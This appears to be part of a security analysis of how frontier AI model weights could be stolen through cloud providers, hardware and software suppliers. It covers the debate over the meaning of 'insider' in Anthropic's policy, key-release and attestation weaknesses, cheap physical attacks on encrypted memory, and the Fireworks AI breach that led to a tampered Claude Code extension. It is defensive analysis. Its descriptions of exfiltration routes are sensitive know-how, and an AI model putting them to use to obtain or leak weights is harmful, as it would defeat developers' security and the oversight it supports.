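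The risk also depends on the size of the group. If each person has a 0.1% chance of being compromised in a year, the illustrative rate used earlier, an attacker has about a 10% chance of compromising at least one of 100 people that year, and about an 86% chance with 2,000 people. These figures don't show how many of those people could do serious harm alone, but a developer that thinks only of the smaller group will probably not investigate the rest.

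### What the dispute left open

By the end, Habryka granted that Anthropic's broad definition was "not wholly inconsistent" and that a decision not to defend against major American competitors could be reasonable, as long as the policy made that decision clear. Karnofsky granted that his own reading might be the unusual one and said he would push for a clarification or revision in the next version. Neither changed his mind about what the existing text meant. Habryka was 75% confident that a neutral third party would side with him.

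Nobody outside the company could rule on it. Under version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic resolves unintentional ambiguities by following the judgment of its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, and aims to clarify the passage in the next update. The policy also provides for a yearly third-party review, but the reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether the security is good enough.

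The public also did not learn how many people at the cloud companies have authorized access to the weights, or whether any of them are executives. Habryka found it strange to count Microsoft's Satya Nadella or Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, who run competing AI businesses, as Anthropic insiders. An authority map would have to record whether they count as insiders.

He suggested three ways to fix the policy. Anthropic could write an explicit exception for major cloud providers, which he liked best. It could choose a word other than "insider" for the people it meant to exclude, or at least define "insider".

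### "Insider" in CISA's and RAND's usage

Karnofsky's reading has some support in general usage. He cited the definition used by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, under which an insider is anyone who has or had authorized access to, or knowledge of, an organization's resources. CISA's examples include contractors, vendors and repair staff who have a badge, as well as employees.

CISA's definition still doesn't settle which company a person is an insider at. A technician with an Amazon badge is clearly an insider at Amazon. The technician is also an insider at Anthropic only if working on a machine that holds Anthropic's weights counts as authorized access to Anthropic's resources, which was the question in dispute.

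CISA also defines the term for a different purpose. It wants organizations to watch over everyone they trust, and a broad definition puts more people under that protection. Anthropic used the term for people its standard did not have to stop, so a broader definition reduces the number of people the standard has to guard against.

RAND's report describes five security levels, the third of which is meant to withstand criminal syndicates and insiders. The two lower levels are for amateurs and for professionals who make a modest effort against any one target. The two higher levels are for the most capable state cyber agencies, in their ordinary operations and in their highest-priority ones. A commenter on Habryka's post searched the report for "insider" and found the phrase "insider threats (e.g., company employees)". The "e.g." suggests that other people count too, but the commenter noted that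 almost everywhere else the report discusses insiders, it mentions only employees.

RAND's report is a natural place to look for a shared meaning of "insider", because Anthropic named it in the RSP as guidance to follow where appropriate, and RAND thanks both Clinton and Karnofsky for contributing to it. But its recommendations are for measures that AI organizations can take themselves, so a developer could follow them closely for its own workforce and still have to work out which ones its cloud provider needs to follow.

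The similar numbering can also mislead readers. Reducing the risk from insiders is a key goal of RAND's third level, whereas Anthropic's ASL-3 excludes the insiders with the most access. Someone who reads "level 3" in a safety case needs to check which organization's scale it refers to.

### Anthropic's policy since version 3.0

The next version of the RSP, 3.0, was a complete rewrite led by Karnofsky and took effect in February 2026. Small revisions followed. In version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026, Anthropic still uses the word "insiders" without defining it. The list of attackers, the footnote and the clause on partners' environments are gone, and the company adopted none of Habryka's three suggestions.

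The old wording still matters somewhat, because Anthropic now commits to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. Williams and Freund found in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, that the company had not lowered any existing protection. However, the fullest description of which people those protections are supposed to stop is in a superseded document, and it includes a disputed footnote.

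The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. One recommendation is close to the claim that no single person can cause a catastrophe. Once AI systems can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams, a developer should make a strong argument that catastrophe would not become much easier to cause, even for "malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access". Anthropic expects this to require controls on "employees and contractors", up to and including the chief executive.

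"Other insiders" must mean people besides employees, and the mention of contractors shows that they are included. Anthropic does not say whether the term also covers the staff of a hosting partner, who are neither its employees nor, in the usual sense, its contractors. Anthropic also says it cannot commit to these recommendations on its own. Williams and Freund point out that the company moved RAND's fourth security level, which it had earlier presented as a future commitment, into the same set of recommendations.

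Anthropic also writes that developers subject to a credible industry-wide safety regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their model weights. Google and Microsoft develop advanced models as well as hosting Anthropic's, so under such a regime Anthropic's threat model could exclude the corporate thieves in Habryka's scenario. That might be sensible for theft ordered by a company, but it would not make the company's technicians any harder to bribe or deceive.

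Anthropic's plan for this stage includes logging all critical AI development work and using AI to search the logs for "concerning behavior by insiders (humans as well as AI systems themselves)". This wording counts the company's AI systems as insiders but leaves it unclear whether its partners' staff are included. The logs cover Anthropic's internal development, so they would include a technician's visit to a server rack only if the provider shared its records.

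Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, which have to describe its security measures and how well they work. These reports might not include the missing detail, because the company is allowed to redact them to protect sensitive information, including about organizations it works with, or to honor contracts with third parties. Independent reviewers see a nearly complete text, but Anthropic has to appoint them only in limited circumstances, such as when a report on a highly capable model is heavily redacted.

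Anthropic deals with suppliers more explicitly outside the RSP. In its Transparency Hub, a public overview of its voluntary commitments, Anthropic (2026) states that vendors that "store, process, or host Anthropic data or infrastructure" must accept additional security terms in their contracts. These vendors must maintain a documented security program, undergo independent audits and hold recognized certifications. All suppliers must also apply standards equivalent to Anthropic's vendor code across their own supply chains. This requirement covers fourth parties (the suppliers' own suppliers), with whom Anthropic has no contract, although the code deals mainly with legal compliance, labor, sourcing and data protection.

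These terms clearly cover hosting companies, which makes them more useful here than the word "insider". But they bind the company rather than the individual people an authority map is about. One engineer at a certified provider could still have enough access to take the weights. Anthropic also states on the same page that "two-party controls" protect its models, with separate validation of each user's access. It does not say whether an administrator at the cloud provider would need the second party's approval.

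### Other developers' frameworks

The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommend one of RAND's security levels for each capability threshold. This tells readers more precisely how strong the security is meant to be than a phrase such as "highly protected", but it also adopts RAND's loose use of "insider". Google runs its own cloud, so many of the people with access who would be outsiders at Anthropic are Google employees. An employee-centered definition therefore leaves out fewer people at Google, though it still leaves out subcontractors and hardware suppliers.

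The security part of OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework is organized by types of control, such as giving each person only the access they need, checking the software supply chain and commissioning outside audits. Unlike Anthropic's list of attackers, this list does not depend on a definition of "insider", but it leaves unclear where the controls apply. For instance, a developer can follow the access rule on the accounts it issues while a host's administrators use accounts that the developer never sees.

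### European and American law

Williams and Freund write that company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. A legal text that names contractors or outside parties can remove some of the ambiguity about who counts as an insider, but it does not necessarily set a standard of protection.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must specify which attackers their security is meant to withstand, including insiders. The measures against insiders include background checks on employees and contractors who have or might reasonably obtain access to unreleased model weights. "Might reasonably obtain" is a better test than authorization because it includes people who are technically able to reach the weights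 without permission. The code's weakness is that "contractors" leaves out technicians whom the cloud provider employs directly. These technicians have no contract with the developer, so a developer could check all its own contractors without checking them.

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer secures unreleased model weights against unauthorized modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". That phrase covers a cloud technician whether or not the technician counts as an insider. But the law lets the developer decide how strong the security should be, and a general description that never mentions its cloud providers could satisfy the requirement. Anthropic complies with SB 53 through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, and treats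 its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The legal duty to follow a published framework therefore does not automatically make every promise in the Responsible Scaling Policy a legal obligation.

SB 53's whistleblower protections are narrower, applying to AI developers' employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A contract data worker or cloud technician who noticed that someone was trying to recruit them would have to rely on other laws or their own employer's procedures. This is a practical gap for a developer worried about manipulation, because the target may be the only person who knows about the attempt.

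The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used different wording, requiring developers to describe their protections for models "within the large developer's control". It is debatable whether a copy of the weights on another company's machine fits that description, because the developer decides what the copy is used for but the host controls the building and the hardware. The state later amended the act to follow California's law more closely.

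## Cloud operations staff

The authority map has to record what a technician at a hosting company can do, whatever a policy calls that technician. What the technician can do changes as the weights move through the data center, because different people have access to a file on a disk, a key in transit and a model in use, and different controls protect each one.

### The path of the weights through a rented data center

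A developer normally encrypts the weights before storing them with a cloud provider. To run the model, a server fetches the encrypted file, gets the key from a key management service and decrypts the weights in its own memory. It then passes them to accelerators, the specialized chips that do a model's arithmetic. Technicians eventually remove and discard the disks and boards.

| Step | Who could intervene | Control meant to stop them | What the control leaves open |
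|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted storage | Storage administrators, support staff who handle backups | Encryption of the file | Copying the file and waiting for a key; unencrypted copies elsewhere |
| Key release | Staff who run the key service, anyone who can edit its rules | Rules on who gets the key, logs of each use | A change to the rules |
| Host memory | Virtualization engineers, firmware administrators, technicians | No login for staff, isolation between programs, encrypted memory | Flaws in the hardware or software, physical attack |
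| Accelerator memory | Firmware and driver administrators, the next customer on the chip | Encrypted transfers, debugging switched off, wiping after use | Chips that lack these features |
| Disposal | Technicians, recycling contractors | Wiping or destroying parts, deleting keys | Parts that leave the building too early |

Managers have no row because they can direct the people in every row.

The encrypted file is of little use to a thief at first, but the thief can keep it until the key leaks or the encryption fails. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and Pattern Labs (a security company now called Irregular), calls this "harvest now, decrypt later". The paper explains how to run a model on a provider's machines without trusting the provider. It covers protecting the weights only while the model is in use, and it warns that insecure backups could undo that protection.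 Checkpoints, the copies a developer saves during training so that it can resume after a failure, pose a similar problem because each one is also a portable copy of the model, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) points out. In the talk *Security* (2025), Thiergart, a co-lead of an industry task force on RAND's highest security level, mentioned that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their laptops.

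An analyst can easily overlook the most dangerous permission at the key-release step. A key service follows one policy that lists who may decrypt and another that determines who may edit that list. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain, anyone who can edit the list can in effect decrypt the weights. In their example, an attacker takes over the developer's administrator account at Amazon's cloud, finds the encrypted weights and the key that protects them, and adds itself to the list. One compromised administrator is enough, even if the map shows that this person has no right to decrypt anything.

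The provider may be able to do the same. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that a provider that runs its own key service essentially has access to it, both over the network and in the building. The developer can instead run a key service on its own machine, but then has to build it securely and protect the connection. It can also run the service inside the model's protected environment so that the key never leaves it, which is in effect what RAND's two highest levels require. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

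Once the weights are in host memory, the virtualization engineers matter most. They maintain the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical server among several customers, and on an ordinary system its administrators can read everything on the machine. Firmware administrators work at a lower level than the hypervisor. Most servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets staff restart the machine, change its startup settings and install firmware remotely. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, warn that this controller works independently of the operating system and that malicious firmware can survive a complete reinstallation. An attacker may also be able to reach other servers, because the same management network reaches the whole cluster. The Foundation for American Innovation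 recommends giving that network the strictest protection in the data center.

Accelerators have their own memory. Guo and Tomlinson note that if nobody clears it after a job, the next customer on the chip may be able to read what is left. Disk disposal is easier to secure if the weights were always encrypted on disk, because deleting the key then makes them unreadable on every discarded disk. Deleting the key doesn't help if a technician takes a disk on which a careless engineer stored an unencrypted copy.

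No established standard yet specifies what a developer should ask of its provider at each of these steps. The NIST draft, which was open for public comment until September 25, 2026, states this. It counts contractors and administrators among the insider threats and describes a three-way "trust dilemma" in which customers, model owners and data center operators each need protection from the others. However, Guo and Tomlinson leave personnel, the building and the supply chain to a separate project. The Foundation for American Innovation considered sophisticated insiders and physical security, and found that the most widely used security standards were not designed for AI training. But it analyzed only data centers with a single owner and a single tenant, not rented ones.

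### Amazon's claim that its staff have no access

Amazon Web Services (AWS) makes the strongest public claim about its own staff. AWS says that Nitro, the hardware and software underneath its modern servers, is designed so that nobody can log in to a host machine or read a customer's memory. Staff doing maintenance, including those with the highest privileges, have to use a limited set of logged commands, none of which reveals customer data. *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, a post by Liguori, a senior engineer at the company, adds that Nitro has no equivalent of a "root" user, the all-powerful account on most systems. AWSInsider (2024) reported that AWS has extended the claim to data that customers send to accelerators, including its own Trainium chips and several types of server with GPUs. AWS has also written the restrictions into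 its service terms, so violating them would be a breach of contract.

AWS hired the security firm NCC Group to review the claim. *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), the German version of the firm's report, examines seven statements. Four are about access: staff cannot log in to hosts, access stored content, or access encrypted network traffic, and administrative commands cannot reach customer content. The other three are that every administrative command requires authorization, that AWS logs every such command, and that hosts run only tested and signed software. The reviewers concluded that Nitro's design fully supports all seven.

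The reviewers found several features that would limit a corrupt administrator. An administrator's digital token works only for particular machines and expires after a short time. Quotas cap how many machines one person can affect, and changes to permissions go through peer review. The reviewers also looked at Nitro's developers and at the managers who assign staff their tasks and powers. They judged that the process gives a malicious developer no opportunity to add unauthorized functions to the software.

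These judgments are about the system's design, and Redford and Kuan based them mostly on interviews with AWS engineers and documents from AWS. They did no hands-on testing, did not examine in detail how AWS had built the components, and gave no guarantee that the system matches its design. Their review also excluded the hypervisor, the firmware, the Nitro hardware cards, the physical environment and its security controls, and the system's resistance to physical attack.

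The review therefore gives a developer fairly good reason to believe that an AWS support engineer has no ordinary tool for reading its weights, but it barely covers a technician who opens the server. The statement on stored content also applies only to encrypted network disks, and customers could choose to leave theirs unencrypted. A developer that left its disks unencrypted would again have to count storage administrators among the people who might have access to its weights.

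An "independent review" can be a test of a running system or a review of its design, even when the same firm does both. When Google hired NCC Group (2025) to assess Confidential Space, its service for isolated computing, the firm mainly tested the running system. NCC Group's review of how Google protects the keys to one kind of encrypted disk was again a design review, and the firm reports that it took ten person-days. AWS has continued to add evidence since 2023. Its conference presentation (AWS, 2026) describes a progression from hardware isolation to mathematical proof of correctness, which could answer some of the questions about software that the NCC Group review left open.

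Nitro restricts Amazon's staff, but an engineer at the developer who administers the rented machine can still log in to it and read its memory. *Isolate data from your own operators* describes a further option that AWS offers for this, in which the customer builds a machine image that nobody can log in to and that can prove to others what it is running.

### Approval and logging at Google and Microsoft

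Google and Microsoft also offer customers tools for controlling access by the provider's staff. Google's Access Approval requires the customer's consent before an employee can see the customer's content. Its Access Transparency service logs when an employee gains access, including the reason and the country of the employee's office, but not the employee's name. With Microsoft's Customer Lockbox, an engineer who needs customer data to solve a support problem must ask the customer for permission, and the request expires if the customer doesn't answer within four days.

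| Measure | Effect on the provider's staff | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Nitro's restrictions | Prevent access through administrative commands | Physical attack, flaws in Nitro itself |
| AWS's log of administrative commands | Records use | AWS keeps and monitors it |
| Google Access Approval | Prevents access until the customer agrees | Exceptions, careless approvers |
| Google Access Transparency | Records access | The copying may be over before anyone reads the log |
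| Microsoft Customer Lockbox | Prevents access until the customer agrees | Exceptions, careless approvers |

Only preventive controls take a permission away from someone, so the claim that no single person can cause a catastrophe has to rest on them. Logging may deter a bribed engineer who expects to be caught, but it will not stop one who is being blackmailed or has already decided to flee.

An approval tool adds the customer's approval to the cut set, which helps only if the approver reads the requests. Both companies allow access without approval in some emergencies and in response to legal demands, and an attacker inside the provider might be able to make a request look like an emergency. These tools also govern only access through the provider's software, so they don't cover a technician who attaches a device to a server.

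### Microsoft's digital escorts

Approval can fail even when every request has an approver. In July 2025, the news organization ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain cloud systems for the US Department of Defense. Because the department restricts who may handle its sensitive data, the engineers sent instructions to "digital escorts", US citizens with security clearances, who entered the commands for them.

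According to ProPublica, many escorts had far less technical skill than the engineers they were supposed to supervise, and some earned little more than the minimum wage. One escort told ProPublica that they trusted the engineers' work not to be malicious but could not really tell. ProPublica described this as a risk and did not report a known attack.

Microsoft at first defended the arrangement, saying that its staff and contractors followed US government requirements, that workers abroad had no direct access to customer data or systems, and that it had told the government about the escorts. Within days, the company announced that engineers in China would no longer support the department's cloud services, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a review. Former officials told ProPublica that they had not known about the arrangement. In August, ProPublica reported that Microsoft had mentioned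 escorted access in a security plan it gave the department but had not disclosed there that the engineers were in China.

If the department had drawn an authority map from that plan, the map would have listed the escorts, who held the accounts, but omitted the engineers, who decided which commands to run. On paper, each change needed two people, an engineer and an escort. But if the escort entered whatever commands the engineer sent, an attacker needed to control only the engineer.

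An AI developer could be in a similar position even if its provider didn't deceive it, since "support staff with approved access" accurately describes the escorts. To find out who operates its machines, the developer would have to ask who writes the commands, where those people work, who employs them, and whether the person who approves a command could recognize a harmful one.

### Confidential computing and attestation

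All of these measures depend on the provider's staff and software doing what the provider says. Confidential computing is meant to rely on the hardware instead. The processor encrypts a program's data in memory so that the machine's operator cannot read it, and disables debugging features that would reveal what the program is doing. The protected area, called an enclave or a trusted execution environment, can be a single program or a whole virtual machine, the software equivalent of a separate computer. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* explains that early versions had little memory and needed specially written software, whereas confidential virtual machines can run ordinary applications.

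A developer also needs to know that its weights are going into a genuine enclave and not an imitation. It relies on attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which code it is running. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the weights reach the model as follows:

1. The provider's server starts the enclave, and the hardware computes a fingerprint of the code in it.
2. The enclave creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs a document that contains the fingerprint and the public key.
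3. The enclave sends the document to the key service, which checks that the signature is genuine and that the fingerprint belongs to a version the developer has approved.
4. The key service encrypts the weights' key with the enclave's public key and sends it back. Anyone who intercepts the message sees only encrypted data.
5. The enclave recovers the key, decrypts the weights inside its protected memory and runs the model.

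If all the protections work, a virtualization engineer can copy the encrypted file, intercept all the traffic and control the rest of the server, but still can't get the weights. The cloud engineer in the example, who could read decrypted memory and change network rules, would no longer be able to read that memory, and the claim that no single person can cause a catastrophe would hold again.

But the developer now has other people to account for. Chipmaker NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides the work among seven parties and lists what each is trusted with. The platform operator, for example, is trusted to keep the service running but not with unencrypted weights, keys or decrypted memory. According to NVIDIA, confidential computing should keep out anyone who works through normal platform controls, even with privileged access to the host, hypervisor, storage, network or data center. It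 does not protect against a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release service. Anyone who can add a fingerprint to the approved list can have the key sent to code they choose.

The people who write and build the enclave's code have similar power, because that code handles the unencrypted weights. A malicious build engineer could add a function that leaks them, and the hardware would accurately attest to the altered code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest reproducible builds, in which several parties separately compile the same source code and compare the results. Anthropic's summary of its own design describes a small loader, isolated from the rest of the system, that accepts only programs signed by a secure build server. The server requires several engineers to have reviewed the code. This spreads the power over several people, but an administrator who controlled the build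 server might be able to sign a program that nobody had reviewed.

Old enclave versions are also a risk. If engineers retire a version because of a security flaw but leave it on the approved list, an attacker can start it and obtain the key through the normal process.

Keeping the weights secret also does not stop someone from misusing the model without copying it. If the filters that block dangerous requests run outside the enclave, a person who controls the server might be able to send requests straight to the model. To prevent this, a developer would have to put the filters inside the enclave too, or make the enclave reject requests that have not passed through them.

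### Support on AI accelerators

Large models run on accelerators, so protecting the main processor isn't enough. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two solutions. Some accelerators have confidential computing built in. They receive encrypted data, decrypt it only in their private memory and produce their own attestations. Others have to be attached to an enclave on the main processor, and the enclave controls access to them. The two companies concede that this second arrangement isn't fully secure, because the data travels to the accelerator unencrypted.

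NVIDIA's H100 has built-in support for confidential computing. In *Mind the Trust Gap*, Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025) built a chat system that keeps the user's messages encrypted until they reach an attested H100. They found the added delay negligible for a large enough model, such as one with 32 billion parameters. So speed is probably no longer a good reason to go without this protection, at least when the model fits on a single chip.

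The largest models need many chips, so data must also be protected as it moves between them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the connections between chips out of their analysis. NVIDIA advertises encryption for these connections on its newer Blackwell chips, but other manufacturers' support is uneven. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a Substack article by elsiejang1, reports that Google's TPUs did not yet have it, and notes that Anthropic uses TPUs and Amazon's chips as well as NVIDIA's, across three clouds. The weights are then only as secure as the least secure chip or data center that holds them. An authority map for such a developer needs a separate entry for each combination of cloud and chip, because a technician's access may differ between two data centers that run the same model.

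Outsiders also cannot easily tell what anyone has deployed. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open alternative, criticizes Google's Private AI Compute as difficult to verify because its code is closed. It also criticizes Anthropic's paper as a high-level overview without an implementation that others could use. Anthropic's paper suggests that the company understands the problem, but it does not show which Anthropic models, if any, run this way.

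### Physical attacks on encrypted memory

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on encrypted server memory. Each required physical access to the server, but none required much money.

- Battering RAM, by researchers at KU Leuven and two British universities, used equipment that cost about $50 and needed only brief access. It defeated Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP, two widely used forms of confidential computing, on servers with DDR4 memory.
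- WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue, cost under $1,000. It extracted the secret key that an Intel SGX machine uses to sign attestations, also on DDR4.
- TEE.fail, by a team that included some of the same researchers, cost under $1,000 as well. It extended the approach to newer DDR5 servers and to Intel's TDX, which protects whole virtual machines. The team also showed that it could undermine attestation for NVIDIA's accelerators, which depends on the main processor being trustworthy.

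Intel and AMD replied that their products are not meant to resist physical attacks of this kind. AMD said it did not plan to release a fix for TEE.fail. NVIDIA pointed to physical security as a complement to its technical controls. The replies are consistent with NVIDIA's documentation, which lists physical attack among the things confidential computing does not stop.

A stolen attestation key is worse than one compromised server, because an attacker can use it to sign a false statement that another machine is a genuine enclave. The key service may then send that machine the key that decrypts the model weights. The attacker then needs only a copy of the encrypted file, and the technician who opened the server need not touch the developer's own machines. A key service can guard against this by accepting only machines that the developer has registered, but an ordinary attestation identifies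 the hardware and the code, not the building the machine is in.

These results should change how a developer records a data-center technician. Before 2025, the developer could have argued that reading encrypted memory required a well-funded laboratory. The attacks now cost $50 or $1,000, so the main obstacles are skill and time alone with the machine. They still require considerable skill, but a bribed or manipulated technician could follow someone else's instructions. The three teams attacked Intel, AMD and NVIDIA products in their own laboratories. They did not attack Amazon's Nitro or work inside a guarded data center.

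### Is weight security limited by the provider's?

The technical part of the argument over Habryka's post was about this kind of access. Habryka started from the premise that an AI company's weight security "is at most as good as its compute providers' security". He doubted that Anthropic had cameras in the providers' buildings or access logs that the providers could not alter.

A commenter answered that competently built clouds protect customers' data even from someone standing in the data hall, so being near a server does not give a person access to the system. The commenter gave AWS as an example, saying that Nitro has no administrative bypass, that a tamper-resistant chip protects its keys, and that NCC Group found no gaps.

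Habryka replied that exploits have long been readily available to anyone with unlimited access to the hardware. He thought a mildly sophisticated team could read the weights from a typical rack while it was processing them. He also took Anthropic's paper on confidential inference as a sign that the company did not consider current data centers secure against physical attack.

The commenter is right that being in a data hall does not in itself give someone access to the systems there, and many of the people who enter one could do nothing with a running server. But the evidence from NCC Group cannot support the rest of the argument, because the reviewers excluded physical security and physical attack. Habryka based his reply largely on his own impression and on conversations with people in the field. The attacks published shortly before his post support his position on the products they targeted.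 His inference from Anthropic's paper is weaker, since a company might publish design principles before, during or after putting them into practice.

They were also picturing different attackers. The team Habryka pictured has an executive's backing and can take a server out of service for as long as it likes. A lone technician has to avoid cameras and colleagues and keep to a work schedule. AWS's *Nitro System security in context* states that the company strictly controls physical access at the perimeter and the building entrance. Such controls make a technician less likely to succeed alone, but they are much weaker against a manager who can assign the shifts and excuse the technician's absence.

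Suppose there is a chance p each year that someone at the provider tries to take the weights and gets past all the provider's safeguards. Let c be the chance that the developer's protection, such as an enclave with a key service outside the provider's control, then fails too. The yearly chance of theft by this route is p × c. If the developer has no such protection, c is 1 and the developer is as exposed as Habryka says. With invented figures of 1% for p and 5% for c, the chance is 0.05%, a twentieth of what it would be with the provider's security alone.

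The premise is therefore false as a general rule, though it may well be true of a particular developer. The value of c may be very small for a support engineer at a keyboard, but it could be close to 1 for someone who has a day alone with the hardware, if the hardware is one of the products that the 2025 attacks broke.

The premise can also be too generous. A developer that uses three providers, has no protection of its own and faces a 1% chance at each has a yearly chance of about 3%, which is worse than any single provider's. The developer may also be less secure than its providers. Thiergart informally estimated in May 2025 that most leading AI companies were between the second and third of RAND's five security levels, and that some were well below that. An attacker may find it easier to reach such a company through an employee's laptop than through Amazon's data center.

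To rule out technicians as people who could act alone, a developer needs to know how long one of them can be alone with a running server, whether anyone checks the machine afterwards, and who can waive the rules on either. The provider can answer these questions, but the developer can rarely verify the answers itself.

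## Hardware and software suppliers

A cloud technician has to get near a server to attack it, but an engineer at a chipmaker or software company can influence what the developer's machines run without ever seeing them or having an account on them. This is possible because those machines accept the supplier's code. There are many such suppliers. In the AI data center that Guo and Tomlinson describe, the servers that train and run models depend on AI libraries, development kits and other tools, as well as software that schedules the work and firmware that starts each machine before anything else can run.

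### What one person at a supplier could change

A map based on the developer's account lists leaves out most of these people. The table shows the usual arrangement, though suppliers vary widely in how much review they require.

| What the supplier does | What one person there could change | Review that may stand in the way | Why account lists miss the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs firmware | Code that runs beneath the operating system on every machine of that model | Code review, restrictions on using the signing key | The machine checks a signature, not a login |
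| Ships updates | Programs that often run with administrator rights | The supplier's release approval, the developer's own tests | The update runs under one of the developer's own system accounts |
| Maintains a library | Code that the developer's programs load and run | Other maintainers, if there are any; the developer's check of new versions | The maintainer's account is on a public code-hosting site |
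| Runs a build tool | The finished program, while the source code stays clean | An independent rebuild | The list shows a token for the tool, not the people who control the tool |
| Holds a key that the developer issued | Whatever the key opens, if it allows changes | Limits on the key, alerts on its use | The list shows the vendor's name, not the employees who can read the key |

Firmware signing is the clearest example. The supplier signs the finished firmware with a private key, and each chip or board carries the matching public key. When the machine starts or installs an update, it checks the signature and refuses any code that fails. This stops a data-center technician from installing homemade firmware, but if an employee of the supplier can get code signed, every machine of that model would accept it. A careful supplier keeps the private key in a tamper-resistant device and requires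 several people to authorize each use, but an ordinary signature doesn't show how many people approved the release.

The developer can hold back a software update to test it first, but this leaves known flaws open in the meantime. Waiting is becoming riskier. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 vulnerabilities in its October 2026 batch alone and attributed the volume to bug hunting with language models. No customer can examine that many changes, and most customers never see the source code. Testing shows whether an update works, but it is much less likely to expose harmful code that waits for a signal.

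A single library maintainer can have enough access to steal a model's weights. Suppose the program that runs a model loads a small open-source library for compressing data. The library's code runs inside that program, with access to the decrypted weights, and if the program can send data out of the network, so can the library. The maintainer then holds a full cut set. Confidential computing would not help, because the enclave would load the library too.

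An attacker who controls a build tool can alter software without changing its source code. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders altered the company's network-management software while its build system was compiling it. SolarWinds then signed the result and distributed it to as many as 18,000 customers. These intruders broke in from outside, but an engineer who ran such a build system could alter software in the same way.

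A developer can include suppliers in the map by adding a rule for each one: whoever can publish a new version of a program obtains every permission the program has. Leaving out these rules is the missing-route error. The developer can also limit this access by pinning versions, which means that its systems install only files whose fingerprints an engineer has approved. A harmful release then requires both the supplier's employee and the developer's engineer, but only if the engineer reads the changes before approving them.

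### The Fireworks AI incident

A series of thefts in autumn 2026 centered on keys that customers issue to vendors. On October 6, Fireworks AI, which trains and runs open AI models for other businesses, found that someone was misusing its internal credentials. The intruder had reached settings where a limited number of customers had stored keys and tokens for their evaluation jobs. Fireworks at first reported no evidence that anyone had reached customers' models, datasets or queries.

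The company later disclosed further damage, according to the public notices summarized in *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026). On November 9, Fireworks said the intruder had also reached account and billing information and, for a limited set of customers, secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights. It also disclosed that a cloud provider hosting its research machines had a security incident on October 23, which the attacker used a day later to get into Fireworks' development machines, exposing more customer data. That cloud provider is a fourth party to Fireworks' customers, who may never have heard of it.

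Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools that SpaceX owns, had the longest chain of consequences. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* traces it step by step:

1. Cursor had issued Fireworks a key to a storage area that the two companies used to share data. The key allowed reading only. The attacker copied records of users' sessions with coding agents, mostly from 2025.
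2. Some records contained credentials that nobody had removed. With these, the attacker got into online business tools that Cursor uses, and took archived code, some customer-support data and further credentials that users had sent to support.
3. On October 29, the attacker used a stolen internal credential to place tampered copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, in the store from which Cursor's users download extensions.

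The tampered copies stayed there for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received them. The copies tried to give the attackers lasting remote access to each user's computer. Cursor said that a key step would have failed on most machines because it needed administrator rights, according to CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*. Cursor had detected the earlier activity and revoked the Fireworks key, but the attackers already held a credential that could publish extensions, as TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* reports. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) quotes Cursor as saying that this credential came "from the exposed data from our internal system".

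An authority map of Cursor before the attack might have accurately listed Fireworks as able to read one storage area, but someone who started with that permission ended up able to offer harmful code to thousands of programmers. An analyst could have found the route only by asking what was in the storage area, because anyone who can read stored passwords can also get into whatever they open. The incident also affected Anthropic's customers through a marketplace that Anthropic does not run. If an engineer at an AI developer had installed the tampered extension on a machine where it worked, the attacker might have gained that engineer's access as well, though nobody has reported such a case.

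On October 7, someone used compromised credentials to copy images and details of drivers' licenses from a cloud storage environment that Uber had set up specifically for the work of its vendor Fireworks. ITPro's *Thousands of driver's licenses exposed in Uber data breach* counts at least 16,236 affected drivers, with figures from several large states missing. Uber had limited what the credentials could reach, and the attacker got no further into its systems. Uber told Iowa's attorney general that its alerts were on but did not go off, because the credentials were valid and the data moved along routes that the compromise had opened on the vendor's side. Alerts designed to catch intruders have the same difficulty detecting a bribed employee of the vendor, whose login is also valid.

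Notion, which makes software for notes and shared documents, had used Fireworks to classify conversations with its AI assistant so that customers could see how they were using it. The attackers obtained transcripts that Fireworks already held from fewer than 1% of customer workspaces, according to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack*. Most had no names or workspace identifiers, but they contained everything people had typed, possibly including passwords. Fireworks told Notion of the breach on November 2, and Notion at first believed that only artificial test data was affected. It learned on November 6 that the data might be real and got the final list two days later.

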